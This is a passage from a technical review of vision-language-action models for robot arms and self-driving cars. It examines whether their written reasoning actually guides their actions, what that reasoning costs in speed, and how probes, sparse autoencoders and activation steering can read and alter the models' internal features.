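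If a false trace can mislead the model, one remedy is to have it act before it writes. Lin and colleagues call this "decide-then-explain". With r for the reasoning, d for the decision and v for the images and the task, the two orders are:

Reasoning first: p(r, d | v) = p(r | v) × p(d | r, v)

Decision first: p(d, r | v) = p(d | v) × p(r | d, v)

In the second line, the decision depends only on v. The team trained models in both orders and also tried the decision-first order on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks.

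| Method | Car-park F1 | Average path error | Robot-arm success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Reasoning first | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
| Decision first | 74.50% | 1.80 m | 69.2% |

The driving gains are small, and the 62.0% for the robot arm is a baseline from earlier work. Still, the decision-first models did best on all three tasks, even though their text came too late to help with the decision. Lin and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from training, because learning to explain decisions improves the network's internal representation of the scene.

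They acknowledge that the models differ in both their training and the order of their output, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. A hybrid model trained on an even mixture of both orders provides better evidence. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first, so the order seems to matter by itself, at least in a model trained on both. A cleaner test would take a model trained only to reason first and reverse its order without retraining. Lin and colleagues describe such a test for their driving models, but their results tables don't include it.

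Deciding first reduces interpretability, because an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the action. The explanation may still be accurate if the network draws on the same evidence when it acts and when it explains. But a person can no longer correct the car by editing the text, though a false sentence can no longer cause a crash either. Nguyen and colleagues describe this tension as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness: Alpamayo 1.5's text influences what the car does, so errors in it can cause damage, while ORION's errors do little harm because the meaning of its text has so little effect.

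### One robot arm, two opposite results

DeepThinkVLA is a model for robot arms that writes a new trace before every ten movements. Trinh and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks set in the same scene. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

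| Instruction | Trace | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written by the model, then names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | The one the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows test whether the trace causally affects what the robot does. In both, the robot got the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions, and only the trace differed. The correct trace recovered 47.8 percentage points of success, with an improvement in all ten tasks. The scene allows all ten goals, so the robot must have got the right one from the trace rather than the images.

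The trace didn't fully replace the instruction. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success with the correct trace would come within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. They inserted the text in a way that duplicated the markers around it, which may explain some of the shortfall.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model and found almost no benefit from correct reasoning. They built TRUST, a separate network that estimates whether the model's reasoning will be correct while the model is still writing it. If the estimate is low, TRUST steers the next word towards a better continuation. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but across 1,509 attempts, the robot's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

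In a smaller test of 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The team also checked whether the gripper did what the model wrote when it said it would grasp or release something. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and didn't detectably move in the rest. The cases without movement are hard to interpret, since a robot may write "grasp the bottle" several times while its arm is still moving toward it. This delay is a less likely explanation for the movements in the opposite direction.

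The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they gave the robot different information. Karnik and colleagues always left the instruction correct, so the robot could get its goal from the instruction. Trinh and colleagues' largest effect appeared when the instruction was wrong and only the trace contained the goal. Trinh and colleagues also found that swapping names in the trace lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal in an earlier set of runs, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene determines more of what the robot should do. Karnik and colleagues' main test drew on all four groups.

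That may not explain everything. When Karnik and colleagues changed the objects named in the trace, their results were consistent with a loss of at most about 5 points. But their edits differed from those of Trinh and colleagues, who renamed every object, often to something that wasn't in the scene.

### Why some traces matter more than others

One reason is how the text connects to the part of the model that produces the movement. Some designs have no such connection. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study because its path planner doesn't take the written reasoning as an input. ORION compresses its text into a single planning vector, which may lose much of the meaning. Alpamayo's action decoder can draw on the network's internal record of the whole text. But even a direct connection doesn't guarantee that the text matters much. AutoVLA produces its movement tokens right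 after its reasoning trace, with every word available, and the content still has only a modest effect. Finding out what the network does with the words would require analyzing its internal activations, which a later section covers.

The type of output matters too. Lin and colleagues measured how much the trace adds to the probability of the correct decision, compared with padding of the same length:

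c = log p(d | v, r) − log p(d | v, padding)

The average was 1.81 for car-park commands and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the trace made the correct command about six times as likely, but the correct path only about 9% more likely. The one- or two-word command has usually just appeared in the trace, whereas a path's coordinates depend on kerbs, parked cars and the target's exact position, most of which a short text leaves out.

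Text also has more influence when the other inputs leave the choice open. A false sentence made Alpamayo 1.5 drive into a pedestrian at the edge of the road, but not into a car that filled its view. DeepThinkVLA relied on its trace most when neither the scene nor the instruction gave the right goal. A test on easy cases could therefore make a trace look irrelevant even if it would matter in a hard one.

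Training may also affect how closely a robot's actions follow its text. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, editing the reasoning traces had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo 1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning meant to make its text and actions agree. The researchers credit that training, but they also say Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger underlying model and more training data. DeepThinkVLA went through reinforcement learning with a similar purpose, yet its gripper movements still often contradicted its text.

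Lin and colleagues' hybrid model offers cleaner evidence because it has the same architecture as the model that always reasons first. When the hybrid reasoned first, the trace's contribution to car-park commands was only 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the other model, and the two models' F1 scores were almost the same. Training on examples where the decision came first had apparently taught the hybrid to work without the trace.

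### Making the movement match the plan

Correcting a robot's written reasoning can improve what it does only if its movements follow that reasoning. They did in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, where TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 simulated drives where the model had strayed furthest from the recorded route. Over all 888 drives, they fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

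Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, start from the opposite problem, a robot whose plan is right but whose movements don't carry it out. In one of their tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup. Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

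1. The model writes the next step of its plan and proposes several sequences of movements, usually ten.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. Its advantage over the alternatives was larger, up to 15 percentage points, on tasks that combined skills in new ways. For example, a robot that had learned to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C there, might have to put in A and C. With a new background and camera angle, SEAL succeeded in only 45% of attempts, but this was more than 17 points better than the next best method.

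SEAL makes the written plan influence what the robot does, even if the plan has no influence inside the network. If the plan changed from "soup" to "butter", the check would reject the movements that led to the soup. It would enforce a mistaken plan too, so a robot that wrote "vinegar" when someone asked for water would fetch the vinegar more reliably than it would without SEAL. The plan also doesn't reveal why the network proposed those ten sequences of movements. Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the outcome matches the plan, which is a looser standard than requiring the plan to reflect how the robot chose its movements.

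The method depends on accurate predictions. In these experiments, the simulator that predicted the outcomes was a copy of the one the robot worked in. In a real kitchen, the method would need a learned or hand-built model of the room, which might not predict that a wet bottle will slip. SEAL also chooses from only ten proposals, so if all ten are bad, its choice will be bad too.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

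Foutter and colleagues tried to build the link during training. Their driving model writes a trace in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right". It then produces a path. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge whether five pairs of these steps fit together:

- the camera images and the description
- the description and the justification
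- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Checking the last pair is meant to catch a path that fits the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. Each pair gets R = 1 if it is consistent and R = 0 if it isn't. The trace's score is the product R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅, so one inconsistent pair makes it zero. During reinforcement learning, the model gets a higher reward when its path is close to the one a human driver took and when Pinocchio rates the pairs as likely to be consistent.

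Consistency between the text and the path is necessary for faithfulness as Foutter and colleagues define it. In their ideal model, each step depends only on the one before, so the images affect the path only through the text. After writing "turn right", such a model would have no other information that could send it left. A path that contradicts the text therefore proves that something other than the text influenced it.

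But consistency isn't enough to show that the written reasoning determined the action. Suppose a car brakes because its network has learned to slow down at zebra crossings, and it also writes that a pedestrian is crossing, that it must yield, and that it will slow down. If there is a pedestrian, all five pairs are consistent. The car would have braked on an empty crossing too, so the pedestrian wasn't the reason. ORION is a real example, since its text and actions usually agreed, but scrambled text worked just as well.

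The ideal is also too strict to apply literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, so any safe car has to use the images again when it computes its path. A usable definition would have to require that the text determine which action the car takes, but allow the car to use the images for the details of carrying it out.

The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the team used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 German scenes. It gives the share of these scenes in which the model recognised the hazard and changed its path because of it.

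| Training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits path | Correct response to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% | not reported |
| Reward for the path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.5% |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

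Pinocchio made the traces much more consistent than a reward for the path alone did, but the path error was about 4% higher. Its advantage over rewarding a match with an expert's reasoning was smaller, and that method did better on the two pairs that involve the scene description.

The evidence on hazards is thin. Foutter and colleagues report that their model did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo-1.5, which responded correctly in 4.6% of cases, but across 66 scenes that means about five correct responses instead of three. They also used the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label Pinocchio's training data, add the hazards to the images and judge the results. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

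Neither the consistency scores nor the hazard test involved editing the model's traces. The scores would rise whether training with Pinocchio taught the model to act on its reasons or to write better descriptions of a path that it still computes from the images.

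## How much speed and success does written reasoning cost?

A robot has to wait while the model writes its reasoning, even when that reasoning does guide the robot's movements. Researchers have tried several ways to shorten or remove this wait, and most of their methods leave people with less reasoning to read.

### From milliseconds to centimetres

A robot's control rate is the number of new decisions it makes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). In *In-Context VLA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed a vision-language-action model (VLA) with and without written reasoning on the same kind of processor. Without written reasoning, each decision took 73 milliseconds (ms), a rate of 13.6 Hz. With about 256 tokens of reasoning, each decision took 359 ms, a rate of 2.8 Hz.

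An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels this far during one decision:

0.5 m/s × 0.073 s ≈ 4 cm

0.5 m/s × 0.359 s ≈ 18 cm

If a bottle starts to tip just after the camera takes its picture, the robot has to finish its current decision and make another before it can respond. By then the arm may have moved 36 cm if the robot writes out its reasoning, compared with 7 cm if it doesn't. Predicting movements in chunks keeps the arm going in the meantime, but those movements are based on an old image. The arm could slow down, but to cover only 4 cm per decision while the robot writes, it would have to move about a fifth as fast.

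Writing text is slow because the model needs a separate pass through its network for each token, whereas it can process the whole image and instruction in a single pass. The delay depends heavily on the length of the text and the size of the model. Yang and colleagues' figures imply about 1.1 ms per token, which is surprisingly fast if their model has about 7 billion weights, like the one it builds on. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured 4,434 ms per decision for another 7-billion-weight model that writes its reasoning, also on an Nvidia A100.

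*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap from *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025). On the same processor, models that wrote an embodied chain-of-thought first made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, while models of the same design that wrote nothing made 3 to 4. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 1 to 1.7 metres per decision with the text, and 13 to 17 cm without it.

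### Does writing make a robot fail more often?

Yang and colleagues argue that written reasoning also makes robots worse at their tasks. The model writes its reasoning from the same images it uses to act, so the reasoning adds no new evidence and can introduce mistakes. Training examples also contain far more reasoning tokens than action tokens, so the network may mostly learn to write reasoning rather than to act.

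The results don't settle whether written reasoning helps or hurts success. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the model without reasoning succeeded 90.4% of the time. The version that wrote its reasoning succeeded 96.2% of the time in one table, 87.6% in another and 81.5% in a third, which is about six points better, three points worse and nine points worse. On a real humanoid robot, models trained for a single task succeeded in 41.9% of attempts both with and without written reasoning.

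The paper's remedy is to have other software write the text. An object detector and a depth estimator produce a short note on where the gripper and the relevant objects are, and the VLA only reads it. This took 78 ms per decision and succeeded 97.4% of the time on LIBERO. When the VLA had to use its own guess instead of the note, success fell to 84.3%, so the note's content seems to matter. A person can compare the note with the camera image and notice, for example, that the detector has mistaken the vinegar for the water. But the note contains only positions and distances, so it doesn't show what the robot plans to do or why.

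### Reasoning only during training

Lu and colleagues tested whether a robot still needs to write its reasoning once it has learned how. They trained three versions of the same model. The first never learned to write reasoning. The second wrote a reasoning trace before each movement, and the part of the network that produces movements took the trace as input. The third, TacitVLA, was trained on the same text, but the part that produces movements had no access to it, so TacitVLA could act without writing anything.

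The table shows results in a driving simulator and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting position.

| Version | LIBERO-Plus success | Time per decision | Driving score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 67.6% | 147 ms | 46.4% | 127 ms |
| Text before acting | 73.5% | 497 ms | 52.3% | 269 ms |
| Text in training only | 72.9% | 147 ms | 52.5% | 127 ms |

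Training the model to write out its reasoning improved its results by five or six points, and almost all of the gain remained without the writing. Lu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from training, as do Lin and colleagues, who tested models that decide first and explain afterwards.

The averages hide some differences, though. When the camera angle changed, the version that wrote before acting succeeded in 51.5% of attempts, while TacitVLA managed 42.2%, barely more than the 41.0% of the version with no reasoning. On changes to the sensor, TacitVLA did about nine percentage points better than the writing version. The team seems to have trained each version only once for this test, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training, but writing may still help in particular situations.

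*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* also found mixed results. On LIBERO-90, a model that trained with reasoning but skipped it at test time succeeded about 90% of the time, as did one that wrote its reasoning in full. Adding "thinking tokens", which give the model extra computation but no written reasoning, didn't help. On real-robot tasks, the model that wrote its reasoning in full succeeded most often, but the alternatives were about three times as fast. Lu and colleagues point out that the models in this comparison also differed in their training mixture.

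The simulated scores leave out any harm the delay could cause, because a simulator can pause while the model computes. On LIBERO, the arm carries out five movements in 250 ms before it needs new ones. On a real arm, TacitVLA would meet that deadline, but the version that writes out its reasoning first would miss it. In the driving test, the car was supposed to get a new path every 100 ms, and neither version was fast enough.

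By default, TacitVLA produces no written reasoning for an observer to read on these tasks. It can write a trace after choosing its movement, as decide-then-explain models do, but by Lu and colleagues' formula, finishing a trace for every chunk of movements on LIBERO-Plus would raise the time per decision from 147 to about 240 ms.

Text is more useful when it also serves as the robot's memory. In one simulated task, the robot reads two numbers and presses each of two buttons the matching number of times. The camera can't show how many presses it has made, so the model writes each subtask into a list and reads the list before later decisions. Without the list or any training on reasoning, it succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. TacitVLA, which writes the next entry while the arm is moving, succeeded in 74.3%, about the same as when the model wrote before moving. A person can read this list, and the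 robot depends on it. But the list records only what the robot tried to do, so a failed grasp leaves the same entry as a successful one.

### Reusing an older trace

*Fast ECoT* (2025) keeps the written reasoning but reduces the delay it causes. A robot's overall plan usually changes more slowly than its next movement, so the system reuses earlier reasoning, writes different parts of the trace in parallel, and lets the robot act while the writing continues. This made decisions up to 7.5 times faster without retraining the model or lowering its success rate.

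A person can still read a full trace, but part of it may be out of date. If the bottle has just slipped from the gripper, the reused text might still include the step "take the bottle to the person". The method depends on some of the reasoning staying valid for a short time, which is least likely when something has just gone wrong. A display could help by showing when the model wrote each line.

### Reasoning in vectors

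Latent reasoning replaces written reasoning with vectors that the network computes before it acts. Bai and colleagues' model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to write its reasoning and to predict the visual features of the next camera image. The team then gradually replaces the words with vectors until the model writes no reasoning.

LaRA-VLA took 135 ms per decision. Bai and colleagues compared it with the 4,434 ms model and with ThinkAct, which also writes its reasoning and took 7,513 ms. Those two models have about 7 billion weights and LaRA-VLA has 4 billion, so some of the difference in speed comes from size.

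*Think Less, Act Early* (Lei and Shan, 2026) presents AVA-VLA, which starts with a vector and repeatedly adds corrections to it. After each correction, a small network estimates whether another would help, and if not, the robot acts. AVA-VLA averaged 2.3 corrections out of a maximum of five and took 145 ms per decision. Without early stopping, it took 312 ms and was no more successful, although another table in the paper gives only 156 ms for five corrections.

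For driving, *LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains some of the vectors to match the features of a network that reconstructs 3D scenes, and others to match those of a network that predicts video. The vectors therefore contain information about distance and motion, which are hard to express precisely in words.

The table compares text and vectors within each study. The driving score combines safety, progress and comfort.

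| Test | No reasoning | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, four simulated arm tasks | 55.2% | 58.3% | 68.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, driving score | 86.0 | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| Lei and Shan, LIBERO | 91.2% | 78.8% (truncated) | 98.3% |

Vectors did best each time, but every study was testing its own new method. Bai and colleagues ran only 96 attempts per version, so text beat no reasoning by three successes and vectors beat text by ten. The version that scored 68.8% also used a second kind of vector, which predicts the next image. When vectors replaced only the text, the model succeeded in 64.6% of attempts, or six more successes than with text. Luo and colleagues' vectors scored 89.8 without the extra training on distance and motion, so that training accounts for part of their lead.

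Lei and Shan cut their text baseline's reasoning short so that it would finish in about the same time as AVA-VLA, 143 ms. The baseline then did worse than the model with no reasoning. This is a fair test of limiting the time of a model that needs long traces, but not of written reasoning in general. Lu and colleagues' model wrote its short subtask entries in about 60 to 130 ms, so a model trained to write briefly might fit within the same limit, though theirs used a smaller network and a faster processor.

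Lei and Shan also say AVA-VLA is six times as fast as explicit reasoning, based on a comparison with CoT-VLA, which took 892 ms. But CoT-VLA reasons by generating an image of the scene the robot should reach, as Yang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both point out, so the comparison doesn't show how much time written reasoning takes. It also leaves out that a person could look at CoT-VLA's image to see where the robot planned to put the bottle, which they can't do with AVA-VLA.

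### Turning the vectors back into words

*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) offers a compromise in which the model plans in vectors and a separate language model, the verbalizer, can translate the plan into words. Bai and colleagues measured 805 ms per decision for a version with 3 billion weights, much faster than ThinkAct but slower than LaRA-VLA.

The verbalizer starts from the vectors that guide the robot, so its text could in principle be closer to the real plan than an explanation based only on the camera image. But it sometimes produces plausible, inaccurate descriptions. According to the paper, these mistakes don't affect the robot's actions, since the words are only for people to read. Good performance by the robot therefore doesn't show that the text is accurate.

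Good performance doesn't show that the vectors contain good reasoning either. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) make this point in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* and propose another test, in which a second copy of the model has to act on the first copy's vectors. But the second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, so the test shows that the vectors are useful to a nearly identical network, and a person still can't read them. Their method averaged 64.0% success on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 58.0% for π0.5.

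### Can probes replace the lost text?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known fact, such as whether the gripper is closed, from a network's internal vectors. The network doesn't change during this training. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the vectors contain information about that fact.

Lei and Shan trained probes to predict the gripper's position, whether it was open or closed, and the robot's progress on its current subgoal. For progress, the table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

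| Version of the model | Position error | Gripper state correct | Progress (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without latent reasoning | 2.71 cm | 89.1% | 0.58 |
| Without reinforcement learning on the vectors | 1.94 cm | 92.7% | 0.73 |
| Full AVA-VLA | 1.39 cm | 96.2% | 0.84 |

A person learns little from the first two results, because the model already receives the arm's joint positions and the gripper's state as inputs. Ordinary software can calculate the gripper's position from the joint positions, probably with a much smaller error than 1.39 cm. Progress is more interesting because no sensor measures it directly. A display that showed "80% of the way through picking up the bottle" could help someone notice that a robot had lost track of its task. But the probe could predict progress fairly well without latent reasoning, and some of the signal may come from where the arm is and whether the gripper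 has closed.

Bai and colleagues looked for structure differently, by plotting LaRA-VLA's vectors. The vectors fell into separate groups by the part of the reasoning they had replaced, and mostly stayed in those groups when the team blurred the camera images. This shows that the network keeps the parts distinct, but a person who knows that a vector is in the target-object group still doesn't know which object the robot has chosen.

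Probes also reveal only what researchers thought to look for. If the robot picks up vinegar instead of water, all three of Lei and Shan's probes could still correctly show the gripper's position, that it is closed and that the robot has nearly finished. A written trace might have included "pick up the vinegar", which would have revealed the mistake even if the trace didn't cause the movement. Lei and Shan acknowledge that their probes "do not provide a complete human-readable explanation of each decision".

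A probe also can't show that the robot uses the information the probe finds. A network might represent its progress accurately but open the gripper based on the camera image alone. To find out, researchers would have to change only the part of the vector that represents progress and see whether the robot let go of the bottle too early.

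## Can the inside of an end-to-end robot model be read and steered?

Even when a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces no text, it computes a huge set of numbers, called activations, as it turns a camera image into a movement. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A probe can find information in the activations, but explaining why a robot fetched vinegar instead of water also requires knowing whether that information affected the movement.

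Researchers can often find features, which are patterns in a model's activations that stand for something a person can name. In some settings, they can also steer a robot by changing these patterns. But the explanations they draw from activations for particular decisions are still mostly wrong.

### Translating neurons into words

Each layer of a VLA contains a feedforward network, which adds up fixed vectors in varying amounts:

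FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

Here x is the vector for one token, wᵢ is the vector learned in training for neuron i, and the neuron's activation fᵢ(x) sets how much of wᵢ to add.

The network's last step turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Since wᵢ has the same length as the vector that normally enters this step, researchers can put wᵢ through it and see which tokens get the highest probabilities. Häon, Stocking and colleagues did this for two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). For one neuron in π0, the top tokens include "tough", "strength" and "toughness".

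The team sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and checked whether at least 4 of each neuron's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Such patterns were about as common as in the vision-language model that π0 was built from, even though π0 outputs only movements. But a concept can survive from earlier training without affecting what the robot does. For example, the top tokens of one π0 neuron include first names such as Javier and Jorge, which are of little use for moving an arm.

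### Turning up "slow"

To test for an effect, Häon and colleagues grouped neurons with related words into clusters such as "fast", "slow" and "up", some by hand and some with software. They then fixed the activations in one cluster while the model ran:

f̃ᵢ(x) = α if neuron i is in the cluster, and fᵢ(x) otherwise

If a "slow" neuron's activation would normally be 0.5 and the researchers fix it at α = 10, the network adds 20 times as much of that neuron's vector. The activation stays at 10 whatever the camera shows.

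They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks, using clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and values of α from 2 to 20. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. The standardised effect size (the difference divided by the spread of the results) ranged from about 0.1 (negligible) to 1.4 (large). These figures compare "fast" with "slow", so they don't show how much either cluster changed the robot's normal behaviour. They also don't show whether the robot still completed its task.

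The effect also depended on where the neurons were in the network. "Up" clusters from the first half moved the gripper by an average of 0.007 along the measured axis, compared with 0.086 for clusters from the second half and 0.098 for clusters drawn from the whole network.

The team then ran π0-FAST, a version of π0, on a UR5 robot arm. They trained it on 75 examples of carrying a toy penguin at a low, medium or high level, and 120 examples of carrying a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Turning up six "low" neurons produced lower paths than adding "low" to the instruction, while turning up six random neurons made little difference. Turning up clusters of "high" and "fast" neurons gave about the same results as no intervention.

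The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on height. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done. The test also can't separate the effects of "slow" and "safe", because three of the six neurons in the "slow" cluster favour words like "safe" and "safety" instead of "slow".

A fixed α pushes just as hard when the robot is already slow enough. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this by making the smallest change that brings a quantity within a chosen range. They train a linear probe to predict the quantity, such as a movement in one direction, from the activations:

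ξ̂ = W · x + b

If the prediction ξ̂ is above the upper limit ξₘₐₓ, they add this vector to the activations:

u = (ξₘₐₓ − ξ̂) × W / ‖W‖²

Multiplying u by W gives ξₘₐₓ − ξ̂, so the probe's new prediction is exactly ξₘₐₓ. If the prediction was already in range, nothing changes. With π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, this method kept the robot within the limits more often without reducing its performance on the task. It added only about 1% to the computing time.

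However, the formula guarantees only the probe's output, and the rest of the network may not use that information. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore treat observing a feature and controlling it as separate properties, and test both.

### Features spread across many neurons

One neuron often contributes to several concepts, and one concept often involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions uᵢ, using only a few at a time:

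x ≈ b + Σ αᵢ × uᵢ, with most αᵢ equal to zero

Each direction is a candidate feature, and αᵢ measures how active it is. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so a person or a program has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Some features became active across many scenes whenever the robot grasped or carried something. In simulation, adding these features to the model's activations produced the matching behaviour. But most features responded to particular training recordings. One was most active when a robot grasped chess pieces in a certain office, and less active for chessboards elsewhere. Models trained on larger and more varied data had more of the general features.

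These proportions matter because a robot that has memorised its training scenes might fail when someone moves the furniture. The proportions may depend on the method, though. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens at each moment into one vector. Ahmed and colleagues instead gave their autoencoder every token separately. They named each feature by a fixed rule and kept the name only if it was right at least 90% of the time in new episodes. For example, a feature named "gripper closing next" had to become active almost only when the gripper was about to close.

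Many features passed this test, including some on an OpenVLA task that the autoencoder had not been trained on. This doesn't quite refute the finding about memorisation, because Swann and colleagues looked for features active across many scenes, whereas Ahmed and colleagues checked whether a name from their list remained accurate.

### How averaging can stop a robot from working

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested how averaging affects a robot's performance. They replaced activations in five VLAs with sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The table gives the simulated robots' success rates on their tasks.

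| Model | Each token rebuilt separately | Tokens averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A VLA may plan several movements at once, with different token positions for the approach, the grasp and the end of the motion. If every position gets the same average vector, the network loses the differences between these stages. The autoencoder's accuracy score may not reveal this problem, since robots failed even when the autoencoder preserved more than 95% of the variation in the averaged activations.

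But averaging didn't harm every model, and some of the damage came from how the researchers put the result back into the model. When they added a change to the existing activations instead of replacing them, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, though they don't report the same for π0.5. This helps explain how Buurmeijer and colleagues could use averages safely. Their probe reads the average of all the tokens, but their controller adds the same small vector to each token, which preserves the differences between them.

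### Does a feature do what its name suggests?

Ahmed and colleagues tested in simulation whether holding a named feature at a high value made the robot move accordingly. In OpenVLA, it did for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features had little effect.

In π0.5, turning up the feature named for movement along +x made the arm move the opposite way along that axis. The share of steps in the +x direction fell from 36% to 6%. The name still described the feature correctly, because the feature was active when the robot was about to move along +x. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. A person who relied on the name to steer the arm away from a glass could push it into the glass.

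Removing a feature can also be uninformative, because the robot may act the same even if the feature contributes to its decisions. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task showed no effect, depending on the model. They suggest that several features carry the same information.

Better features can make steering more reliable. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each single direction with a small group of directions. The gripper's position, for example, varies in three dimensions. A standard autoencoder may split it into many features, but the new method can keep it in one group.

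In one experiment, a person asked a robot to put an object, such as an apple, in a basket, and the researchers changed the activations for the object's name to make the robot choose another object, such as a banana. Across 60 trials, the robot put the substitute in the basket 93.3% of the time with the new features and 75.0% with standard ones. But when the researchers changed the activations for the camera image instead, standard features transferred better to new scenes, though this test covered only the first planned movements.

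In the basket experiment, the researchers changed neither the robot's instruction nor its camera images, so nothing in a record of its inputs would explain why it chose the banana.

### An instruction can be present without guiding the movement

Grant and colleagues also trained probes to identify what type of instruction a VLA had received. The probes were right more than 99% of the time in the late layers of each model that takes instructions, but the robots' behaviour matched the instructions much less closely. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

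The probes could have told types of instruction apart by simpler cues, such as the presence of particular words, so their high accuracy doesn't prove that the networks represented the meaning of "do not". But the networks did encode some difference in the instruction, and the robot still did the task.

Robots relied more on the instruction when the scene didn't make the goal clear. The table shows success in simulation with the correct instruction and with no instruction. In the "object" tasks, the scene gives strong clues about what to do. In the "goal" tasks, the same scene allows several goals.

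| Model | Object tasks, instruction | Object tasks, none | Goal tasks, instruction | Goal tasks, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

An earlier version of the paper reported that, in both groups, π0.5 did almost as well without an instruction as with one. The revised figures show that the model does use language. They fit better with the experiments on written reasoning traces, where text also had more influence when the scene alone didn't determine the goal.

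### Locating the effect of a word

Activation patching tests which parts of a network carry the effect of changing its input. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug on the left plate. Researchers run the model with this instruction and save its activations, then run it again with "right" in place of "left". In a third run, they keep the changed instruction but replace one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the planned movement shifts back towards the left plate, that layer carries information that affects the choice.

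Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied this to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They measured the effect of each layer ℓ as a change in error:

effect(ℓ) = error with the wrong instruction and the saved activations at ℓ − error with the wrong instruction alone

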